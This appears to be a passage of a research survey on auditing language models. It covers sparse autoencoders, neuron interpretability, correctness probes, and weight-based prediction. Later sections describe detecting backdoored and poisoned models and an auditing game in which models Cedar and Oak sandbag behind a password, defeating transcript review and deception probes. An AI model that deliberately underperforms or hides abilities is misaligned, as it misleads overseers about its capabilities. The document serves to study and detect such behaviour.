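The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² divided by the average squared distance of *x* from its mean. Another is how much the model's performance drops when researchers replace *x* with *x̂* and run the rest of the model. They often compare this drop with the drop from removing the layer's activations altogether. Shi and colleagues point out that the resulting score depends on whether researchers remove the activations by setting them to zero or to their average.

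Counting the features absent from the list is harder, because it requires knowing the true features. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and trained sparse autoencoders with 3,200 features. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match on the list. A different design found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, the designs found between 7% and 43% of the true directions. Researchers don't know the true directions in a real language model, so they can't tell which design has succeeded.

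Feature lists can be partly checked in chess, where the properties of the board are known. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a chess model and measured how well individual features identified these properties. The best lists had a coverage score of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for linear probes on the same activations. Lists made from an untrained model scored 0.11. The trained model's lists therefore captured real information about the board, but much less than the activations contained.

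### Patterns in the unexplained part

Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. To test whether this error is just noise, Engels and colleagues took 329 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and used linear regressions to predict the error from the original activations. The regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared size and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself, averaged over its dimensions. Noise unrelated to the activations would not be predictable from them, so the feature lists must be systematically missing some parts of the activation space.

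Larger lists also had trouble with mostly the same passages as smaller ones. A small autoencoder's error on each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by a constant, predicted a larger one's error well. An auditor who uses a bigger list to cover the hard cases should therefore expect somewhat smaller errors in the same places.

Engels and colleagues separated the part of the error that a linear regression can predict from the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as the lists grew, when the number of active features was held fixed. They infer that the features not yet learned are mainly in the predictable part. New sparse autoencoders trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and gave features that were harder to interpret. But both parts made the model's predictions worse in proportion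 to their size.

For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the unexplained fraction for a list of *n* features, which Shi and colleagues give as

0.186 + 2.708 *n*^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,000 features, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. A list of a billion features is far longer than any that was measured, and the floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation for this type of autoencoder, not a proven limit. One possible cause is that some representations don't consist of a few separate directions. For example, models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a sparse autoencoder may cover a curve with many features that each fit a small piece of it.

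### Published figures that measure different things

Shi and colleagues warn that researchers use the term "dark matter" for quantities that cannot be compared. Their survey includes these:

| Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance in the activations of a middle layer | At least 65% explained |
| Gemma 2 9B | Variance in the activations of one layer, extrapolated to an unlimited list | 18.6% unexplained |
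| An 18-layer language model | Paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that pass through the unexplained part | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which the researchers judged their own explanation satisfying | About a quarter |

The table's figures for Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku measure different things, so they don't show that Gemma is better understood. The Gemma figure measures how closely a feature list can rebuild a set of numbers, and the Haiku figure measures whether people felt they had learned why the model gave an answer. The choice of measure matters even for a single model. In the 18-layer model, a method that describes several layers together raised the share of paths that avoid the unexplained part from 37% to 61%, but raised a related completeness score only from 78% to 80%.

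### How 99.96% and 67% can both be right

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few extremely large values can distort the variance score. Many language models produce these massive activations in a few dimensions at a few positions, often the first in a text. They attract attention from later positions and can be almost the same whatever the text is about. Because variance depends on squared distances, they can account for nearly all of it. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

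Let *w* be the share of the variance along that direction. The total splits into two parts:

unexplained fraction = *w* × (fraction unexplained along the direction) + (1 − *w*) × (fraction unexplained elsewhere)

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is about 99.89%. Out of 100,000 units of variance, about 99,888 lie along the dominant direction, and the other 112 are what Delisle and Tan call "content variance". Their autoencoder missed 33% of the content variance, or 37 units. That is only 0.037% of the total variance, so the standard score is 99.96% explained, which understates the error in the content by a factor of about 890.

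The distortion is largest for Qwen. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported fraction, and in some other collections rescaling the activations removes much of the distortion. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the content error by about a third for Qwen but by less than 5% for the other models they tested, so a large part of the content variance is still missing.

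A corrected score also doesn't show how much the missing part affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into two components. They chose the smaller one for its influence on the model's later words, and it held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this component with that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation. If this is typical, a feature list could explain over 90% of the variance in a concept and miss most of what affects the output. However, the evidence comes from proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

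### Why larger lists don't settle on one inventory

A larger feature list adds features that a smaller one missed, but it also breaks old features into narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. For example, one feature for apostrophes may become several, each for a different context. If the old features were the model's own basic units, the larger list would keep them intact. The narrower features might reflect real distinctions in the model, but the training objective can produce them even when there are none. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two underlying features and showed that a list of 1,000 features could achieve a better combination of error and sparsity than the best list of two.

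A more serious problem for an auditor is absorption, in which a general feature is inactive when a more specific one is active. Suppose the model has a direction *w*₁ for words that begin with S and a perpendicular direction *w*₂ for the word "short". The activations are *w*₁ for most S-words and *w*₁ + *w*₂ for "short". With one feature for each direction, two features are active on "short". The autoencoder can instead give the second feature the direction *w*₁ + *w*₂ and make the first respond to *w*₁ only when *w*₂ is absent. The reconstruction is still perfect, and "short" now needs only one active feature, so a penalty on activity favours this version.

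Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that usually detected words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" carried the information about its first letter, and removing it made the model much less likely to give the right letter. Across many feature lists, average rates of this failure, called absorption, reached about 35%, and they rose with the size of the list. A feature for dangerous pathogens could likewise fail to activate on a pathogen that has its own feature.

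Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are complete and basic units. Adding features from a larger list to a smaller one reduced the smaller list's error by about 10%, so the smaller list was incomplete. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a GPT-2 list. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four simpler ones, and these combinations explained 55% of the variation between the original directions. The features on the larger list may therefore not be basic, although nobody has shown that the model itself uses the simpler ones.

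Lists of the same size can also differ when only the random starting point changes. Researchers usually count two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. By this standard, Leask and colleagues matched 94% of the features in two small lists, while Paulo and Belrose matched only about 30% in larger lists for Llama 3 8B.

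Delisle and Tan found that the features that seem most important can be the least reproducible. They ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match on a list from another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

Massive activations explain much of this result. An autoencoder can represent the dominant direction (1, 0) with one feature, or with two that point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose second components cancel. Many other pairs work equally well, so different training runs end up with different pairs. Removing one feature of a pair leaves the other's second component uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed feature look important. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the strengths, which favours the single feature, agreement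 among the top 50 features in GPT-2 rose from 6% to 95%.

Removing the dominant direction also made the top features much more consistent, but agreement across whole lists stayed between 44% and 68%. Part of the remaining disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Gerasimov and colleagues found that recurring features carry most of the useful signal, and that the others tend to lie in subspaces that recur, so two lists may describe the same subspace using different directions. But an auditor reads the descriptions of individual features, and those would still differ.

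### The case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers don't need a second network, in which case these difficulties would matter less. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier helped find the examples that persuaded many researchers of superposition. He now thinks he and others misread those examples.

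The main examples came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neurons in its last layer made sense. If superposition was the cause, a network with the same number of neurons and the same training data should be just as hard to interpret. But when Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions of different sizes, the largest about 300 times the size of the smallest. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

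He also re-examined the one circuit that he and Chris Olah had published as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. He found that no later neuron reads that combination. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

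In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative extremes separately. He thinks most apparent mixtures of roles come from neurons that gradually extend their role during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

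Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be before it counts and on what counts as one thing. The companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gives firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each input raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined, and then tested the descriptions in three ways:

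- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- Agents used them to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are important because people find patterns easily. In a 2021 study of BERT that Shi and colleagues describe, annotators saw a pattern in the top examples for 80% of the coordinates they examined and for 82% of random directions. A description that predicts new activations is much better evidence than one that only sounds plausible.

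Another advantage of neurons for auditing is that their activations determine an MLP's output exactly, so the list of neurons leaves no variance unexplained, and every auditor of the same model gets the same list. The descriptions of those neurons may still be incomplete. If 3% of neurons are not understood, that is 30,000 neurons in a model with a million. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and give the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role concerning tornadoes. Anyone who had only the description "Colorado" would miss the second role. The list of neurons also leaves out the attention heads, which performed most of the computation in the GPT-2 name circuit.

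### What the critics dispute

Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who used linear probes to read the board from Othello-GPT, finds the work interesting but says that approximating what each neuron does is not the same as understanding how the network works (*前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性*, from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, 2026).

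The 97% and 0.01% figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Cammarata counts neurons whose role someone can describe. Hilton's organisation asks whether an explanation accounts for what the network computes. By that standard, even its 432-parameter network is only partly understood, though researchers can say what several of its units do. The evidence for Cammarata's narrower claim seems good. It undermines a major reason for thinking that neurons are unreadable, and the companion study extends the finding to a recent language model. But it doesn't refute superposition in general, since a concept could still be spread over many neurons that each have a sensible description.

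### Can absence from a list show absence from the model?

Current feature lists can't show that a model lacks an ability. An ability may be missing from the list because it lies in the part of the model's activity that the list doesn't explain, because another feature has absorbed it, or because it was too rare in the texts used to make the list. Researchers have typically trained each sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B on 500 million tokens. A feature that is active on one token in a billion has about a 61% chance of never occurring in such a sample. Auditors can add texts on dangerous subjects, but only on those they have thought of.

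Even a perfect list of features would not show everything a model can do, because an ability is not a single feature. To write instructions for making a poison, a model might need only the features for ordinary chemistry and for numbered steps, along with weights that combine them in the right way, and nothing on the list would look alarming. Finding out what the model can do with its features requires examining how it computes with them or testing its behaviour.

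A developer could make a feature list complete for one layer by permanently replacing that layer's activations with their reconstruction from the list, so that nothing outside the list could pass through. This may greatly impair the model, since Marks and colleagues found that deleting the unexplained part from the main stream of activations severely disrupted the model they studied. The result would also apply only to the altered model, which could still combine harmless features into a harmful ability.

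Absence from a feature list can still be evidence when researchers know how often the method misses similar things. In the chess study, the lists did worst on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and linear probes had trouble with the same six. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it more likely that the model represents those concepts poorly. The researchers could make this comparison because they could name the concepts and label examples of them.

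How strongly an empty search of a feature list suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on the detection rate, the chance that the list would reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and the list has a 50% detection rate and no false positives. After finding nothing, the auditor should still put the chance at one in three. With a 90% detection rate, the chance falls to about 9%. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail if they rest on incomplete understanding, and not knowing the detection rate is an example of this. Auditors could estimate the rate by training similar abilities into copies of the model and counting how many the list reveals. The estimate would apply to a hidden ability only if the model represents it in much the same way as the planted ones.

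## Forecasting right and wrong answers from activations and weights

A feature list describes what a model represents, but an auditor still has to work out what the model can do. Some researchers skip this step and try to predict performance directly. They use activations to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, and weights to predict a network's average accuracy on a known task. A few have tried the harder problem of working out what a network does from its weights, without being told its task.

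### Predicting one answer before the model gives it

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for signs of a right or wrong answer in the activations before the model writes anything. They recorded the activations *h* at one layer as the model finished reading a question, and then let it answer. They averaged the activations over the questions it got right (μ₁) and over those it got wrong (μ₀). Their probe is the direction from one average to the other, *w* = μ₁ − μ₀, and a new question's score is its position along that direction:

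score = (*h* − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

The measure of the probe's success was its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right scores higher than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. Suppose the questions the model gets right score 5, 4 and 2, and those it gets wrong score 3 and 1. The question it gets right scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. AUC depends only on how the scores rank the questions, so a yes-or-no forecast also requires a threshold.

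The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They trained each probe on trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate model, and they also asked each model how confident it was. These are the AUCs, averaged over the six models:

| Test questions | Probe | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
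|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text classifier does slightly better than the probe, even though it has no access to the model. It loses most of its skill on other subjects, whereas the probe transfers fairly well to everything except medals and word problems. The probe did as well with 2,560 training questions as with all 48,540.

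Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the probe beats the best alternative on arithmetic by 28 to 39 points, but their results show an exception for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model. Asking that model for its confidence scored 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

Probes generally did reasonably well on datasets they had trained on, so the activations may still contain a useful signal for word problems, even though the probes failed to transfer to them. The directions that the researchers found with the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that each partly reflects cues peculiar to its dataset. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe trained on one subject will work on another.

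### Does the probe only detect hard questions?

Almost any model can give Albert Einstein's year of birth, so a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly might score well just by detecting how famous a person is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes to predict one model's correctness from a different model's activations. If these probes work as well as probes trained on the model's own activations, then its own activations add no information about whether it will be correct.

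The main experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and a further experiment added a model with 32 billion. On complete test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is also a fairly good sign that Llama will. This overlap could hide information specific to Llama, so the researchers tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

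On these questions, the answer depended on the type of task:

- **Facts.** The model's own activations were better in nearly all comparisons, by up to 0.034 in AUC when averaged over layers. The difference was statistically significant in 9 of 12 cases. It was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones.
- **Mathematics.** The model's own activations had no consistent advantage, and other models' activations were often slightly better.

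Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends partly on what a particular model can retrieve from memory, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem itself. This seems plausible, but the advantage on factual questions is very small. The published percentages imply that, averaged over layers, the model's own probe reached an AUC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the disputed questions.

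The choice of questions also works against the other model's probe. Activations indicating that the other model will succeed normally suggest that the target model will too, but on these questions they suggest that the target will fail. The comparison is therefore evidence that activations contain some information specific to each model, but it doesn't measure well how much that information improves an ordinary forecast. On the complete test sets, it barely improved the forecast. An auditor without access to a model's internals could do about as well with the activations of a similar open model, as long as they have enough of the target's graded answers to train the probe.

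### A model that always says yes

A probe can distinguish valid from invalid conclusions even when the model's answers do not. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half were valid, and each of the others contained a single edit that made it invalid, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

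Most of this information is still present at the last step. The model scores "yes" and "no", and answers "yes" if the margin, the "yes" score minus the "no" score, is above zero. The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89, but it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always answered "yes". Villuri and colleagues left the model unchanged and raised the threshold from zero to about 2.9. They chose this value using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure.

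| Method | Access needed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | text | 50% |
| Margin with a fitted threshold | output scores | 81% |
| Answer after four worked examples | text | 81% |
| Probe | activations | 90% |
| Answer after extended reasoning | text | 90% |

A single number thus closes about three quarters of the gap between the answers and the probe, without access to activations. Letting the model reason at length closes all of it. The worked examples help mainly by shifting the margins so that about half of them fall below zero, and they change the order of the margins little. In versions with 4 and 8 billion weights, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's.

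The 0.96 score also overstates how much logical reasoning the small model had done. A similar probe scored 0.82 when the model saw the conclusion without the premises, because some sabotaged conclusions are implausible on their own. The best evidence that the model checked conclusions against the premises comes from conclusions that use the same words in swapped roles, where the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

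Villuri and colleagues ruled out such cues with a second task, in which the model had to verify where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. The model again always said yes. After two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. After four to six moves, the probe's AUC was only 0.58, so there was little for internal access to recover. This result covers only what the model had worked out before answering, not whether it could solve the task by writing out each step.

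Finally, they had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict from the activations, before each conclusion was written, whether it would be correct. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on new logical structures. This is a reason to compare any correctness probe with such measures as well as with other models.

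The model that always says yes also shows how an accurate forecast can mislead. It is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, so the probe for validity also predicts correctness very well. An auditor could use it to predict nearly every success and failure, and wrongly conclude that the model can't recognise a sabotaged conclusion, even though it can when given four worked examples. The probe predicts performance under the prompt that produced its training labels, and better elicitation can change that performance.

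### Predicting average accuracy from weights

Forecasting a network's overall accuracy on a known task is easier in some ways, because the predictor can learn from other networks. Researchers train many small networks on the same task with different settings, measure each one's accuracy, and train a predictor to estimate accuracy from the weights. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues found that simple statistics of the weights accounted for at least 98% of the variation in accuracy across such networks.

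In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) compare newer predictors by how well they rank unseen networks. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On one collection of image classifiers with three hidden layers, the best method based on weights scored 0.941, so it ordered about 97% of pairs correctly. On a collection with more varied designs, the best such method scored 0.885.

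Running the networks usually works better than examining their weights. Sarangi and colleagues' method runs each network on a small set of learned inputs and records the activations at every layer. It scored 0.965 and 0.940 on those two collections. On small transformers that classify news articles, it scored 0.916, only slightly above the best weight-based method's 0.914.

None of these predictors explains how a network reaches its answers, unlike the estimates that the Alignment Research Center is trying to derive from a network's structure. They also require a collection of similar networks whose accuracy is already known. Nobody has thousands of frontier models trained on the same data with different settings, and a task without a test would provide no accuracies to learn from.

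### How many inputs identify a network?

A network's responses to a few inputs predict its accuracy well, and enough responses can determine its output on every input. Sarangi and colleagues prove that if two networks share a design with *q* weights and give exactly the same outputs on 2*q* + 1 randomly chosen inputs, they give the same outputs on every input. They use "probes" to mean these test inputs instead of classifiers.

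The theorem requires the network's function to be analytic, which roughly means built from smooth formulas such as tanh. An analytic function's values in a small region fix its values everywhere, much as *n* + 1 points fix a polynomial of degree *n*. The result fails for networks with ReLU units, which have corners. A network with three such units can compute

*y* = ReLU(*x* − 0.1) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.2) + ReLU(*x* − 0.3)

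The network's output is zero everywhere except between 0.1 and 0.3, where it rises to a small peak. A tester who tries 0, 0.5 and 1 can't tell this network from one that always outputs zero. However many inputs the tester adds, another peak could always fit in a gap between them.

Also recording the activations reduces the number of inputs needed. Each layer computes its activations *x*ᵢ = σ(*Wx*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*), where σ is the function that each unit applies. If σ is reversible, every input gives linear equations for the weights *W* and *b*, and solving them normally takes only a few more inputs than the layer has units. The theorem for this case requires σ to be analytic, reversible and not a polynomial, and it holds for almost all weights. For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues prove only that enough random inputs identify the function approximately, on average over a chosen distribution,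 so a rare behaviour can still be missed.

Even for smooth networks, the theorem offers little help with auditing large models. Testing a model with 70 billion weights would take about 140 billion inputs. The theorem also requires outputs to match exactly, but a smooth network can approximate the peak above so closely that the difference is lost to rounding. It holds for almost all points in a continuous space of inputs, which doesn't guarantee that it holds for ordinary text. And an auditor who has the weights doesn't need the theorem, because the weights already determine the function.

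### Training a language model to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to answer questions about other networks from their weights alone. These networks are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the vectors for their input words. A small learned layer converts each row of weights into a form the language model can process alongside a question.

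They first tested whether the language model could work out what such a transformer would output. When it had to carry out several operations at once, its score plateaued at 45%, which it could reach while ignoring the weights of those operations. It succeeded when it only had to multiply weights by activations, one step at a time, and ordinary code handled the other steps. Together, the model and the code predicted the outputs of new transformers with 99% accuracy.

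For auditing, they trained the language model, which they call an oracle, to answer 17 questions about a network's weights, such as whether the network has inactive units. The training networks had harmless abnormalities but no backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off. They then tested whether the oracle could find backdoors. Its AUC was 0.93 for the standard type and 0.81 over four types, including some that are faint or disguised. A simple statistic of the attention weights also reached 0.93 on the standard type but fell to 0.45 on faint backdoors, where the oracle scored 0.77.

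At the setting where the oracle caught 94% of standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 100 networks out of 10,000 had a backdoor, it would flag 94 of those and 1,980 clean ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged networks would have a backdoor. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle detects statistical traces of a backdoor instead of the mechanism. Starting from the version that had learned to simulate transformers lowered the AUC over the four types from 0.81 to 0.73, which fits that view.

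### Naming a task nobody has stated

Correctness probes need graded answers, and accuracy predictors need graded networks, so both extend tests that somebody has already run. To find an ability nobody has thought to test, an auditor would need something closer to reading a network without knowing its task. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do this for small networks without special training or tools. From a list of 17,253 weights, it recognised a network that plays the video game Breakout. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that the report's work on the language model Qwen relied on Python programs, so it isn't evidence that Astra can read weights unaided.

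*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the result on games. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, and did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. But the prompt explains which inputs stand for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid, so the sizes of the first layer's weights give a rough picture of the board that people can read too.

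To test whether Astra could identify more than a game's layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified all nine holes and named the game, but wrongly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to stand still. In another game, it described an asteroid's descent past moving hazards almost perfectly, but did not identify the spaceship below as the source of the hazards, and labeled the game Frogger.

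Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave image classifiers with about 125,000 weights to Claude Opus 5.5, with less help from the prompt. The model's local arithmetic was often very good. When Ahmed had stopped training a network after three steps, the model inferred that training had lasted about three steps. Its account of what the networks recognise was much less reliable. It mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos, and said it was 70% confident.

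One of Ahmed's controls helps explain such errors. CIFAR-10, an image dataset, has ten classes in a standard order, four vehicles and six animals. When he changed the order of a network's outputs, Claude still found the four outputs that belong together. It then named them according to the standard order, so it labeled the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses. Claude had found the grouping in the weights but taken the names from its memory of the dataset. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and working through 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader.

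Goworek and colleagues also tested language models, which are closer to what auditors care about. They gave Astra the weights of two models, 190 million each, and said that one model was poisoned, meaning that its training data had taught it to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra picked the right one in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison was added only in extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour. Its evidence in the successful runs was that a few rare symbols had received training in one model but not the other, probably because they occurred in the gibberish.

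Even these models are small compared with Llama 3.3 70B, which has nearly 400 times as many weights as the poisoned model and about 35 million times as many as the transformers in *Weight Oracles*. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding all of a network's weights to a language model will take too much compute beyond a few million weights. An auditor of a large model would therefore have to compress the weights or choose which ones to read, and could lose traces of the ability they were looking for.

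## Concealed abilities: a test of ways to detect deliberate underperformance

A low score on a test of a dangerous ability doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The prompt may be poor, as with the small Qwen3 model that called every conclusion valid until its prompt included worked examples. Earlier training may have suppressed the ability without removing it, which can happen when a developer tries to make a model forget something. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

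### Five models, two of them hiding an ability

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team of researchers prepare five language models and another team try to find out which of them were sandbagging. Baobab, Maple and Yew did not sandbag, while Cedar and Oak did worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. To show that they still had the ability, Cedar and Oak each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task.

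The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions (a test called GPQA Diamond), hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. Cedar underperformed on many of them, Oak only on the hacking challenges. The auditors had the models' weights, could change any prompt, and could compare each model with a weaker one that they knew to be honest. They spent 160 person-hours without training the models and then another 80 in which they could train them. These are their estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

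| Model | Hid an ability? | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | no | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | no | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | no | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model before training and two afterwards, while coin flips would get 2.5 right on average. The rules required high confidence to win, so the auditors probably overstated their confidence in some cases. Their one correct verdict before training, on Oak, was partly luck, because they suspected it most strongly on the reasoning puzzles, where it wasn't sandbagging.

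### Judging by outputs

Reading the models' answers misled the auditors. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, and before training they were confident it was the only model fit for release. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's answers thought its accuracy of 49.9% might be a deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong. Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, but the auditors had expected it to be more capable, so they took its mistakes as signs of sandbagging.

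They also tried many prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any model improved by a suspicious amount. Cedar improved less than Yew, and honest models often improved with prompts unrelated to the task. In an easier trial round, reading transcripts had caught one of two sandbagging models without a false accusation. These methods can expose clumsy sandbagging, but the final round showed that careful preparation can defeat them.

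A test from neuropsychology looks for deliberate underperformance using only the number of right answers. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing gets about 25 right and has roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to do badly favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding right answers. The test misses a model that always picks the second option, because that model also gets about 25 right. The test would also miss a model that scores 50 when it could score 90.

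### Probes for deception

The auditors used probes to detect signs of deception, not to predict whether an answer would be correct. They told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained a linear probe to tell the honest and dishonest cases apart. On many tasks, Cedar's probe scores were clearly higher than those of the honest comparison model. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that Cedar's probe scores fell when it received its password, and that its additional correct answers didn't fully explain the drop.

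The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on this, and they had some reason not to. The probes also reacted to harmless habits in Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high only because the auditors had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The auditors noticed that something was wrong with Oak's probe because its score didn't rise when they told the model to do badly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such probes vary from model to model and carry over poorly between types of deception.

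Researchers tried two more methods after the game, when they already knew the answers. With sparse autoencoders, they found that features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active in Cedar and Oak. But on the same tests, the original model's most active feature was for refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything, so an auditor could have accused it of deliberate underperformance too.

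The other method adds random noise to a model's weights, which may disrupt whatever holds its performance down. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't. The gains varied too much to determine whether a model was sandbagging in an individual case.

### One correct demonstration

Training was the most effective method. The auditors took one transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus, solved a problem from the test. They trained the suspect model on it many times and kept the version that scored best. Cedar then scored higher than it had when given its password, and it improved most on the tasks where it had underperformed the most.

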